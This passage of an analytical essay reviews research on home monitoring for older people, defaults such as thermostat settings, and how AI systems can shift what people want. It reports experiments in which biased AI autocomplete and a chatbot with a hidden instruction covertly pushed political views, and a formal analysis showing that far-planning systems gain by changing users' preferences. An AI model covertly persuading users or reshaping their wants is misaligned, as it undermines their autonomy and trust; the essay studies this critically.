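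These differences affect the choice of threshold. In the example above, the lower threshold produces about 12 false alarms for every real emergency. By Horvitz's rule, such an alert is worth raising only if catching an emergency does more than 12 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. A son who lies awake worrying that his mother has fallen will be sure it does. His mother may disagree if she finds every call to his office humiliating and is not much afraid of dying. Both could be applying the rule correctly, since they weigh the benefits and harms differently. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between their judgments, perhaps without knowing that they disagree.

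The order of the phone calls also affects a resident's privacy. If the call centre rings her before contacting her daughter, she can say that she is fine and keep a late night to herself. The Medicaid paper cites gerontologists who liken this monitoring to life in an institution, where carers step in when someone departs from the usual routine. A resident may have moved into independent housing to avoid that.

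### Reassurance from a daily button

OKEachDay, the British service in Fothergill and colleagues' interviews, uses a button instead of sensors. Users press "OK" at an agreed time each day. If they don't, staff phone them, then a contact they have named, and in a critical case the emergency services. The service treats a missed press as a sign that something may be wrong, whereas in Mozer's house silence counted as approval. Users said that pressing the button gave them a sense of agency, and some saw sensors as intrusive and disempowering by comparison.

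*Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being* (Fothergill, Latham and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial of the same service in north-west England, run to find out whether a larger trial would be practical. Thirty people completed it, 13 with the service and 17 on a waiting list. After eight weeks, mental well-being had risen by 1.5 points among those with the service and fallen by one point among the others. A quality-of-life score that covers control and autonomy fell slightly in both groups. With so few people, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and two people on the waiting list received the service by mistake. The researchers estimated that a larger trial would need 150 people.

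The interviews after the trial reflect better on the service. Participants described it as a comfort blanket and liked the staff, who rang when they forgot to press the button. On average they gave it 7.7 out of 10 for helping them live independently. One lonely participant skipped the button every day to get a phone call. The service's rules would count each missed press as a sign of possible trouble, and in a sense it was, but the button wasn't meant to detect loneliness.

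Others found the button a chore. "It did tie me down," said a woman who was relieved when the trial ended, and another participant withdrew because they were afraid of falling when they got up to press it. Many thought the service would suit people in worse health than themselves. One participant recommended it for those who couldn't leave the house, adding, "I'm only eighty and I can still get about."

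This reluctance complicates things for systems that learn a person's routine, because a system installed once daily life is becoming difficult would learn those difficulties as normal. In *Perceptions of In-home Monitoring Technology for Activities of Daily Living*, Camp, Johnston and colleagues interviewed 33 British adults, and those aged 55 to 69 said they would not have sensors at home until daily life was becoming a struggle.

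### Trials of sensor systems

The best-designed test of sensors took place in Chile. Taramasco, Rimassa and Martinez (2022), in *Improvement in Quality of Life with Use of Ambient-Assisted Living*, randomly assigned 69 older people who lived alone to usual care or a system called Quida. Its sensors monitored for problems including gas leaks, falls and unusual inactivity. After an alert, relatives were notified and a call centre phoned the person to ask how they were.

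The trial's main outcome was a standard quality-of-life score, on which 1 means full health. At the end, the median was 0.70 with Quida and 0.80 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). The improvement in the paper's title comes from comparing changes in score. The Quida group's scores rose by a median of 0.135, while the other group's did not change, a statistically significant difference.

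But the Quida group had started much lower, at 0.59 against 0.80. A group that happens to score low at the start tends to score higher at the next measurement even without help, because some of the low scores were due to chance. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say their sample was too small to account fully for starting scores. They also report that participants did not know who had received which treatment, which is hard to believe because the Quida group had thermal sensors in their bedrooms. Quida may have made people feel safer and better, but the trial is weak evidence that it did.

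Patel and Gunnarsson (2012), in *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, reported more favourable results for QuietCare. They compared two similar facilities for a year and found that the one with the system had significantly fewer falls per week and that more of its residents stayed on. Patel worked for GE Healthcare, whose parent company's name was on the product. A bigger problem is that the study included only one facility of each kind, so a better night shift or healthier residents could have produced the same result. Assisted-living facilities also have staff close by, who can respond to an alert in ways that a relative across town can't.

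### A robot that speaks first

ElliQ, a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, offers conversation as well as safety to older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp with a touchscreen beside it. It suggests activities, keeps track of medicines and offers to set up calls to friends. It also starts conversations, and Small (2026) reports in *'She Makes Me Laugh'* that it talks to its owner 30 times a day.

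The best-known claim about ElliQ is that it reduced loneliness by 95% in New York State. Robotics 24/7 reported that the figure comes from a joint announcement by the maker and the state's Office for the Aging, which together had given the robot to more than 800 people. The announcement doesn't make clear whether 95% of users felt less lonely or the average user's loneliness fell by 95%, which would be a remarkably large drop. Small adds that the result covers people who used the robot for at least 30 days, so it would leave out anyone who unplugged it after a week, and the robot is least likely to have helped those people. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) also mentions a large improvement in well-being, but describes the data as unpublished.

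The OKEachDay trial shows why a comparison group matters. Loneliness rose by two points among people with the service, but it rose by the same amount among those on the waiting list. Without the waiting list, the daily check-in would have seemed to make people lonelier. A fall in loneliness among ElliQ's users could be just as misleading without a comparison group, for instance if the robot arrived when they were at their loneliest. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist who has published on the robot, told The Robot Report that one study of it was "primarily run by the company itself" with 15 government organisations. ElliQ may still help. Many users are plainly fond of it, and Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

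The maker of the ElliQ robot has thought about user choice more carefully than most. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's code of ethics, and two of the paper's seven authors are the company's chief executive and product lead. If a relative suggests a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ asks the user and promotes the goal only if the user agrees. Health professionals can set some goals directly, including medication instructions. The robot limits how often it approaches the user each day, and it will not handle financial data even if asked. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, and the paper does not test how closely the robot follows them.

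In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, the chief executive, Dor Skuler, described a woman who repeatedly said she felt unwell. ElliQ asked whether it could tell her contact person. She went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had become sepsis. "The robot doesn't do anything without a user's permission," Skuler said. That is true of the message to her contact, but not of the conversations ElliQ starts, and according to the code, users often trust and follow its unprompted recommendations. Still, the woman could have said no, at the risk of her life, while QuietCare's residents had no such choice when they failed to answer the phone.

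### When the person has dementia

Asking permission protects someone only if they can understand the question and remember what they agreed to. The favourable findings above come almost entirely from people who could. The Chilean trial excluded anyone with a history of dementia. Berridge and her colleagues left out four current QuietCare users because of serious illness or dementia, so the interviews omit people who may have lived with the sensors without being able to object. Care homes use robotic seals and cats to calm people with dementia, but ElliQ's designers had a different group of users in mind.

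One of the main arguments for passive monitoring is that some people cannot judge their own condition well. *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury* suggests that sensors may be particularly useful to them. An OK button does little to protect someone who forgets what it is for, whereas a motion detector requires no action from the user. The features that gave other users the most control are therefore the first to fail for this group. If a call centre rings a confused man and he says he is fine, his answer may be unreliable, and it may not mean he has decided against involving his family.

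Systems that help with daily tasks can prompt a person to act or act for them. A prompt to turn off the hob leaves the action to the person, but it works only if they can follow it. Cutting the power automatically doesn't require their cooperation, but it also interrupts people who are cooking slowly but competently. A trial of either approach would need to count the meals people stopped cooking as well as the fires prevented. Results from people without dementia can't show how well either would work for people with dementia, because much depends on how a person reacts to an unexpected voice or a cooker that has switched off.

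Consent is difficult because the ability to give it can come and go. A review quoted in the Medicaid paper concluded that remote monitoring of people with memory loss raises "serious ethical challenges" that urgently need analysis. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to a particular decision and time. Anyone who decides on another person's behalf must consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity, and when. This approach works better for a single decision, such as whether to have an operation, than for a sensor that runs all day. For example, a woman might agree to the sensors in the morning but be frightened by one that evening.

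Some of these decisions can wait. A carer can ask an older woman again on a good morning whether she minds the sensor on her refrigerator door, and take it down if she does. A pan burning on the hob needs an immediate response, so either she has agreed beforehand to have the hob shut off or somebody else has to decide for her.

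## How defaults and repeated help change what people want

Suppose an AI assistant infers from a woman's calendar that she often gets home late, and starts ordering dinner for her on weekdays. A year later she hardly ever cooks. She may have come to prefer the deliveries, or she may have been meaning to cancel them for months. She may accept them out of habit, or have become a worse cook. Her order history could look the same in all of these cases, but the assistant has changed what she wants only in the first.

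### Four reasons to stop cooking

Inertia means staying with an arrangement because changing it takes effort or attention. If the woman would rather cook but keeps putting off the cancellation, what she wants has not changed. A habit is something a person does in a familiar situation without deciding to, such as opening a delivery app on the train home. If she has lost skill, she may still wish she cooked but no longer cook well enough to enjoy it. If her preference has shifted, what she wants has changed.

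A few changes to her routine would help tell these apart. The assistant could end the standing order, so she gets a delivery only when she asks for one. It could have her plan the week's dinners on Sunday, with nothing selected in advance. Or she could take cooking lessons.

| Why she stopped cooking | If the standing order ends | If she plans the week on Sunday | After cooking lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
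| Inertia | Cooks again | Chooses to cook | Little difference |
| Habit | Orders by hand without thinking | Chooses to cook, but may order anyway | Little difference |
| Loss of skill | Orders by hand, with regret | Chooses delivery | Goes back to cooking |
| Preference shift | Orders by hand, gladly | Chooses delivery | Still chooses delivery |

Real cases are harder to classify because one person can have all four at once. Mozer's annoyance at having to use light switches again could have been habit or a changed preference, though he presumably still knew how to use them. Someone who tries delivery and finds that she likes it is also hard to classify. If one good meal would have won her over a year earlier, she has probably learned about tastes she already had rather than acquired new ones.

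### Cooler offices and cooler bedrooms

Thermostats are convenient for testing defaults because they record every setting. *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment in an office building of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The researchers lowered the default temperature on office thermostats during the winter heating season and recorded the settings staff chose over six weeks.

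Each 1°C cut in the default lowered the office staff's temperature settings by 0.38°C on average. The drop would have been a full degree if the staff had not cared about the temperature, and zero if they had all known exactly what they wanted and taken the trouble to set it. Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of the 0.38°C drop, or about 0.25°C, to the behaviour of the people in the offices.

Cutting the default by 1°C reduced the chosen temperature more than cutting it by 2°C did. According to Nelson-Poteet's *Nudgeable, to a Degree* (2025), a master's thesis that discusses the experiment, the more extreme defaults prompted people to override them, which eliminated the savings. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less affected by the default. The working-paper version of the study reports no evidence that shared and single offices differed, although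 people who share an office might be expected to leave the dial alone out of politeness.

Brown and colleagues suggested two explanations specific to temperature. People may not feel any difference within a certain range, so they react only when the temperature moves outside it. Or a gradual change may widen the range in which they are comfortable. Only the second would be a preference shift. The recorded settings can't distinguish the two, because people would leave the thermostat alone whether they couldn't feel the difference or had got used to it. The researchers could have tested this by asking staff to set a blank thermostat before and after the winter.

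Nelson-Poteet ran a similar experiment in 566 student bedrooms at the University of Delaware. Each thermostat let students move the room's heating and cooling range up or down by up to 3°F. For four weeks in autumn 2024, university staff repeatedly reset the thermostats in four groups of rooms to a cooler default without telling the students. They switched two groups straight to the coolest setting, 3°F below the usual range, and lowered the other two to it by a degree a week.

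Two weeks after the last reset, the four groups' average settings were still 2.5°F to 2.7°F below the usual range, compared with 1.7°F below it in rooms without the resets. The difference could reflect a lasting taste for cooler rooms or just inertia. The final resets had left all four groups at the coolest setting, so a student who changed nothing afterward would still have had that setting.

The students' own accounts support inertia as an explanation. Of the 235 who answered a survey afterwards, more than 80% said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier. About a quarter had not known how. More than a quarter thought their thermostat was faulty, although inspections found no broken ones. One student in a pilot had tried the thermostat once and found that "it didn't work, so I never did so again". A mistaken belief like this differs from all four effects in the table,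 and the remedy is to explain how the thermostat works. Only a fifth of the students answered the survey, so the percentages are rough.

The default caused only part of the fall. Thermostats in the rooms without resets also started at the usual range, and students lowered them by about 1.7°F on their own within a few weeks. The thesis found no advantage for gradual changes. By the fourth week, all four groups averaged between 2.84°F and 2.91°F below the usual range. Since the thermostats allowed no more than 3°F, the groups had little room to differ.

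The timing of an effect can also help identify its cause. In *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, Egebark and Ekström (2013) changed the default on printers at a large Swedish university from single-sided to double-sided. Daily paper use fell by 15%, and they concluded that the default determined about a third of all printing. The drop was immediate and lasted at least six months. A new taste for double-sided pages would probably have taken weeks to develop, so an effect that appears in full at once is more likely to come from inertia. Six months of double-sided printing could still have created a habit or a preference. Switching the default back would have shown whether people chose double-sided printing themselves.

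### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Thermostats and printers record only what people do, but researchers studying AI writing assistants have also asked people what they think. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on public issues. Some wrote with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had secretly told to favour one side. If someone typed "In my view" in an essay on the death penalty, the tool might offer to finish the sentence with an argument for abolition.

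*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments in more detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, those with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the view it was biased towards than those who wrote unaided. A third group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, changed their opinions less than the autocomplete group did. In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand and found that they had since changed.

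Most participants did not realise this had happened. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. This complicates the idea that people come to believe what they have written, although a suggestion can influence an essay without appearing in it word for word. The researchers considered several mechanisms, such as people inferring their views from their own essays or having one side's arguments fresh in their minds, but did not design the experiments to distinguish between them.

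The experiments measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing, so they don't show whether the shift was a lasting change in what people want or a brief change in what they say. If the arguments were merely fresh in people's minds, the shift might disappear by the next morning.

Telling people that the tool was biased, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Warnings work better against open persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view held by most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. People can discount what a distrusted opponent says. It may be harder to discount half a sentence that appears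 while they are still working out what they think, and a general warning about bias does not identify a rival party to distrust.

Some of the effect of writing assistants is closer to inertia, with people leaving text as the assistant wrote it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults gave opinions on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from their rating, their notes or their own full paragraph, and the researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Some of the unedited paragraphs must have been accurate, but participants may have left others alone because they were close enough.

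Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) show how quickly people can stop checking an AI's suggestions. One participant read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then "kinda started believing in it" and began pressing the tab key before reaching the end. Trust seems to have become a habit within a single essay. People whose views or style differed from the AI's were less happy with it, so the effect probably depends on people liking the early suggestions.

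Repeated use may matter more than how much personal information an assistant has. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's survey answers, and a third had no personal information. Whichever version people used, their sense that the chatbot was competent, useful and close to them changed mainly with repeated exposure.

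The study also found that asking an AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people. This is close to a change in preference, since it concerns whom they want to turn to. But all three groups talked to a chatbot, and without a group that did something else for the five days, it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every evening.

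### Eight weeks of covert argument

Experiments that last an hour or a few days can't show whether a small influence builds up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. Everyone used the ordinary version for the first four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to a version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on a related subject, such as household finances or the economic effects of AI, this version mentioned the policy in passing and argued against the user's existing view.

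The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question measure detected a tiny covert effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation.

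One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the participants with the covert version had not seen it mention the policy. The researchers therefore added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and prompts about money to the home page, but four in ten still never saw a mention.

The rarity of persuasive exchanges can't be the whole explanation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested plenty of openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as the third with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

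Timing also makes the difference between the open and covert effects look larger. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last read a remark about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was almost three times the overall figure, though these people were not a random sample. In a separate test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. About 60% of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

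The half-point shift from biased autocomplete is about the same size as the effect of the open conversation, although the subjects and questions were different. Researchers measured both effects immediately. Eight weeks of covert remarks did not produce a shift that large, so it would be risky to assume that a year of biased autocomplete would add up to many such shifts.

### Why a dinner is different from an argument

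An assistant that acts does not need an opening in the conversation, which was the main obstacle in the basic-income experiment. It can order dinner every weekday whether or not the woman mentions food. Her tastes could also change as she eats the meals and gets used to free evenings, even if the assistant never argues for delivery. On this view, the 1-point result could badly understate the effect of anticipatory action.

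Other differences point the opposite way. People give up nothing by changing an answer about basic income, and few have received one, so few can check the arguments against experience. The woman can taste her dinner, and if it is bad every night, repetition may make her dislike delivery more. Political attitudes and tastes in food may also respond to different things, so I think even the direction of the error is unknown.

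Influence is harder to detect when an assistant makes no argument. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could look for it. Their participants also rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. But an auditor who reviewed a year of dinner orders might find each one punctual and sensible without learning whether the woman's tastes had changed.

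Very little long-term field evidence measures what people want rather than what they do. Egebark and Ekström's six-month result is about how much paper people used. The Delaware students' thermostat settings lasted for two weeks after the resets, but the survey asked why they left the thermostat alone, not whether their ideal temperature had changed. Velez and colleagues asked people for their opinions every week for about two months, but the questions were about a government policy. A long randomised trial could measure wants directly by asking households to plan their dinners without a default, once before they get an assistant and again a year later.

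### Whose wants should the assistant satisfy?

Even perfect measurements would not show which wants the assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. The usual model of an AI system that makes decisions has one reward function, R, which scores outcomes for the user. They replace it with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, with one for each state of mind θ that the person could be in. The system's actions can then change the person as well as the world:

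T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of situation sₜ₊₁ and state of mind θₜ₊₁ next week, given this week's situation, state of mind and system action aₜ. Ordering dinner changes what is on the table (s) and may slightly change how much the woman likes delivery (θ).

Suppose a user values each week of cooking at 1.0 and each week of automatic delivery at 0.4. Repeated delivery raises its value to 1.2, while the value of cooking stays the same. Over ten weeks, cooking scores 10 and delivery scores 4 under her original preferences, so the assistant should leave her to cook. Delivery scores 12 under her later preferences and cooking still scores 10, so the assistant should keep ordering.

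A system could also score each week by what she wants that week. If the value of delivery rises by 0.2 a week until it reaches 1.2, the first four weeks score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the other six score 1.2 each.

| Whose wants count | Ten weeks of cooking | Ten weeks of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier wants | 10 | 4 |
| Her later wants, after repeated delivery | 10 | 12 |
| Her wants in each week | 10 | 10 |

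The tie in the last row depends on the length of the plan. Over four weeks, delivery scores 2.8 and cooking 4. Over a year, delivery scores 60.4 and cooking 52. An assistant that planned a month ahead would not try to change what she wants, while one that planned a year ahead would accept a few disappointing weeks because she would then be easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where the person can change only once and can't change back. If she would be more satisfied in the long run after the change than she could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing her.

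Having a system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, a recommender system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because the damage to the user's trust comes later.

These standards resemble ones already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time in effect scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to using their later wants, since the answer may have influenced the person who rates it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a system which helps to form people's preferences also helps to produce the signals its developers train it on. All of this can happen even if no designer wants to manipulate anyone and no seller profits from the deliveries.

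One advantage of relying on the earlier wants is that the assistant gains nothing by changing them. But people have good reasons to change their minds, and an assistant that always served the woman's first answer would hold her to it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start. Serving earlier wants can even cause the change it was meant to prevent. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one if his assistant motivates him to become one.

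Her later wants have the advantage of experience, since she now knows what a year of deliveries is like, but they depend on what the assistant did. If she cooks for ten weeks, she ends up scoring cooking at 10 and delivery at 4. If she gets deliveries, she ends up scoring delivery at 12 and cooking at 10. She later approves of what happened in either case, so the assistant can't use her approval to decide which course to take. It also can't choose delivery simply because 12 is higher than 10. The two scores may come from different states of mind, and it is unclear what it means to value something 20% more in one than in the other.

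The numbers alone are not enough to answer the question. Suppose we replace cooking with watching television, and delivery with practising the piano, which is a chore at first (0.4) and a pleasure later (1.2). The arithmetic is identical, but many people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that the same influence in their own examples can look welcome if the story is different.

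They compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. Their own most cautious proposal permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants the person could come to have. Delivery fails this test because it scores 4 by her earlier wants, while being left to cook scores 10. The piano practice also fails.

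*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how a change came about. A person whose moral judgements drift may have stopped considering all the information in front of them, or may have worked out what they really think. An AI system should arguably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. To tell them apart, a designer would need to know what caused the change, which order histories don't record.

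A person's wishes about her own future tastes matter too. Someone who takes up the piano usually hopes to come to enjoy playing it. The woman with the deliveries may have had no view on whether she wanted to come to prefer them, because the assistant never asked. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such a wish, though they suggest adding one. The wish could change after months of deliveries, so the assistant would need to ask her before they began.

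## When the system also serves someone else's goals

The dinner-ordering assistant in the earlier example had nothing to gain from the woman's taste for delivery. Suppose a delivery company now pays the assistant's maker for every order. The most direct way for that payment to reach her kitchen is as an extra term in the score that the assistant maximises:

score = U + w × M

U is how good an outcome is for the user, M is how good it is for the other party, and w is the weight the other party gets. As before, she values a week of cooking at 1.0 and a week of delivery at 0.4. If M is 1 for delivery and 0 for cooking, the assistant will order delivery whenever w is above 0.6. Once repeated deliveries have led her to value a week of delivery at 0.8, any weight above 0.2 is enough, so the company needs less influence the longer the arrangement lasts.

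The maker could also earn the same money without changing the score. It could make delivery the default, limit overrides (for example, by refusing cancellations after noon), or let her pick every meal herself from a list that ranks the paying restaurants first.

A system with two goals is not a problem in itself. Mozer's house balanced comfort against saving energy, but he wanted both and paid the energy bill. With most smart thermostats, someone else also wants to save energy. By 2019, 170 American energy providers were subsidising the devices.

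### Savings that did not appear

Two randomised trials in California tested whether the thermostats save energy. Honeywell, which made the thermostats, and Opower, which designed their app, ran the trials with the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues analysed the results in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022). Opower supplied the data and could check the paper for factual errors, but it did not pay the researchers.

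Recruiters signed up homeowners at malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. Of the 1,379 households with electricity records, 689 were offered a free thermostat with professional installation, and 690 kept their existing thermostats. About 73% of the households offered the new thermostat ended up with it. Owners set their own schedule, and the thermostat learned how heating and cooling affected the house so it could time the changes.

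The interface favored saving energy. When people chose a temperature, it showed them what similar households had chosen and rated their choice for efficiency. If someone temporarily picked a setting that used less energy than the schedule, the thermostat offered to make it permanent. Brandon and colleagues describe no similar offer for settings that used more energy.

Over 18 months, the thermostats lowered electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.70%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas for similar homes. An earlier draft, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), ruled out savings above 4.3% for electricity and 2.9% for gas. The trials therefore contradict the gas prediction but were too imprecise to test the electricity prediction.

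The researchers looked at logs from 372 of the homes to find out what went wrong. The schedules were sensible, with typical settings in line with the US Department of Energy's advice (78°F for cooling, 68°F for heating). But people overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, mostly to make the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter.

Brandon and colleagues conclude that this behaviour cancelled the savings. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the savings did not appear. The researchers had no temperature records from the homes with old thermostats, so they could not tell whether the new device made people adjust the temperature more often. Households that overrode less than the median did not use significantly less gas than the comparison group. The tenth of households that overrode most used about 30% more, but they may have been people who like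 a warm house and would have used more gas with any thermostat.

The trials are fairly reassuring about control. The thermostat nudged people towards the funder's goal, but they could and did change the temperature themselves. However, they were overriding a schedule they had set, and the logs don't show why. Someone who plans for 66°F in the evening and turns it up to 70°F may have learned that 66°F is too cold, or may have given in to a brief chill and later regretted the bill.

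The draft's title reflects the funder's view, and the later version compares overriding the thermostat to patients not taking their medicine. The comparison seems unfair, because nobody had prescribed a temperature. Brandon and colleagues do acknowledge that people wanted more than energy savings. An owner who got a more comfortable house for the same bill might think the thermostat had worked well, but the trials did not measure comfort.

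Weak evidence also suggests that people will adopt the utility's goal when asked. On 18 days, Pacific Gas and Electric appealed to its customers to use less power, and homes with the new thermostats used 4.0% less electricity than the comparison group. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no detectable effect, so this result could easily be due to chance.

A funder can sometimes save energy without asking residents to give anything up. Kelsven and Weber's *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes a pilot in Washington State that put free Nest thermostats in 176 homes with heat pumps. Installers turned on a "Max Savings" option that limited use of the expensive backup heater. Participants had to let the utility collect their thermostat data and promise not to change the assigned password for at least two weeks.

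In the eight homes with usable measurements, the heat pump's average run lengthened from 13.6 to 29.8 minutes, and longer runs are more efficient. Total running time fell even in homes that became slightly warmer. The evidence is limited, since it covers so few homes and only a few weeks of measurements before the change. But a change like this does not require anyone to give up comfort, so residents have little reason to override it.

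Factory defaults are a less dependable tool. In *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?*, Meier, Ueno and colleagues (2019) examined data donated by owners of ecobee thermostats in 8,575 American homes. The average settings were cooler than the defaults in both winter and summer, which saves energy on heating but uses more on cooling. These owners were probably more interested in technology than most people, and an average can hide many people who never changed the defaults.

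### When the utility adjusts the temperature

Many utilities go beyond nudging and pay customers to let them adjust thermostats directly on hot afternoons, when air conditioning strains the grid. One example is Xcel Energy's AC Rewards program in Colorado. In the summer of 2020, Xcel called 15 "events" of four or six hours each. It cooled homes for two hours beforehand and then raised the thermostat setting by 4°F. Customers could opt out by changing the temperature.

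Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes a report by consultants who surveyed participants that summer. Only 44% of those surveyed after an event knew it had happened. Of those who knew, 44% said they had opted out, or about 20% of everyone surveyed, assuming nobody opted out without knowing about the event. Most of those who opted out had noticed the temperature change rather than a notification.

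The right to opt out was therefore useful to fewer than half of the customers on any given day, though some of the others were presumably out or already comfortable. The consultants also sent the survey after a day with no event, and at least a third of respondents still reported a change in comfort. About 90% of participants said they were likely to stay in the programme.

Confusion about who was controlling the thermostat came up more than once. Some customers also had eco+, the thermostat maker's own energy-saving feature, and could not tell its adjustments from Xcel's. "I don't really know who's doing what to my thermostat anymore," one said in a focus group. A customer in that position can still adjust the temperature but does not know which company to complain to or which programme to leave.

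Defaults are also used at sign-up. The consultants interviewed eight other utilities and reported that some of them automatically enrolled thermostat buyers who did not untick a box at the online checkout. The report lists this among effective website features. It does raise enrolment, but a box left ticked is poor evidence that the buyer wants a utility to control the air conditioning.

Other programmes have measured overrides directly. The figures below count different things, so they give only a rough range.

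| Programme or data | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xcel Energy, Colorado, 2020 | Surveyed customers who said they opted out of an event | 20% |
| Southern California Edison, 2019 | Participants who used an override to leave an event | about 15% |
| Donated ecobee data | Utility control that users overrode | 35% |

The ecobee figure comes from *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*. The Southern California figure comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response*, a study of 403 thermostats in which overrides by about 15% of participants halved the reduction in cooling load. One likely reason is that an air conditioner uses a lot of power to cool a house that has already warmed up, and it does so when the grid has the least spare capacity.

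Utilities have a strong interest in preventing households from overriding their thermostats during demand response events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* covers about 5,000 households and calls anticipating and reducing overrides "critical" to a programme's success. A household's past overrides were among the factors that influenced its later ones. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response* (2021) suggests using such data to tailor events so that they succeed more often and disturb people less.

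That would be good for both sides, but a utility could also use the same predictions to call on the households that complain least and leave the others alone. Its override rate would fall, and on the hottest afternoons it would rely on people who are easy-going, out at work, or unaware that they can object.

A programme can also withhold rewards from people who override it. Under Google's *Rush Hour Rewards Program Agreement*, Nest owners in British Columbia can change the temperature during an event but may lose their reward if they do. This seems fair, since the reward pays for going without some cooling. In 2019 a regulator in South Dakota asked Xcel Energy why customers who could opt out should get a rebate. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs and might change the terms for customers who "abused" them. This was vaguer than Google's warning, and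 it did not specify how many opt-outs would be too many.

### The Colorado lockout

On a Tuesday in August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit, Xcel removed customers' option to override its control of their thermostats. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, 22,000 Colorado customers lost control of their thermostats for hours. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78°F or 79°F. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F.

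Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. It said this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an event. Emmett Romine, a company vice president, stressed that customers had chosen to join, in return for $100 at enrolment and $25 a year. Talarico said he had no idea a lockout was possible.

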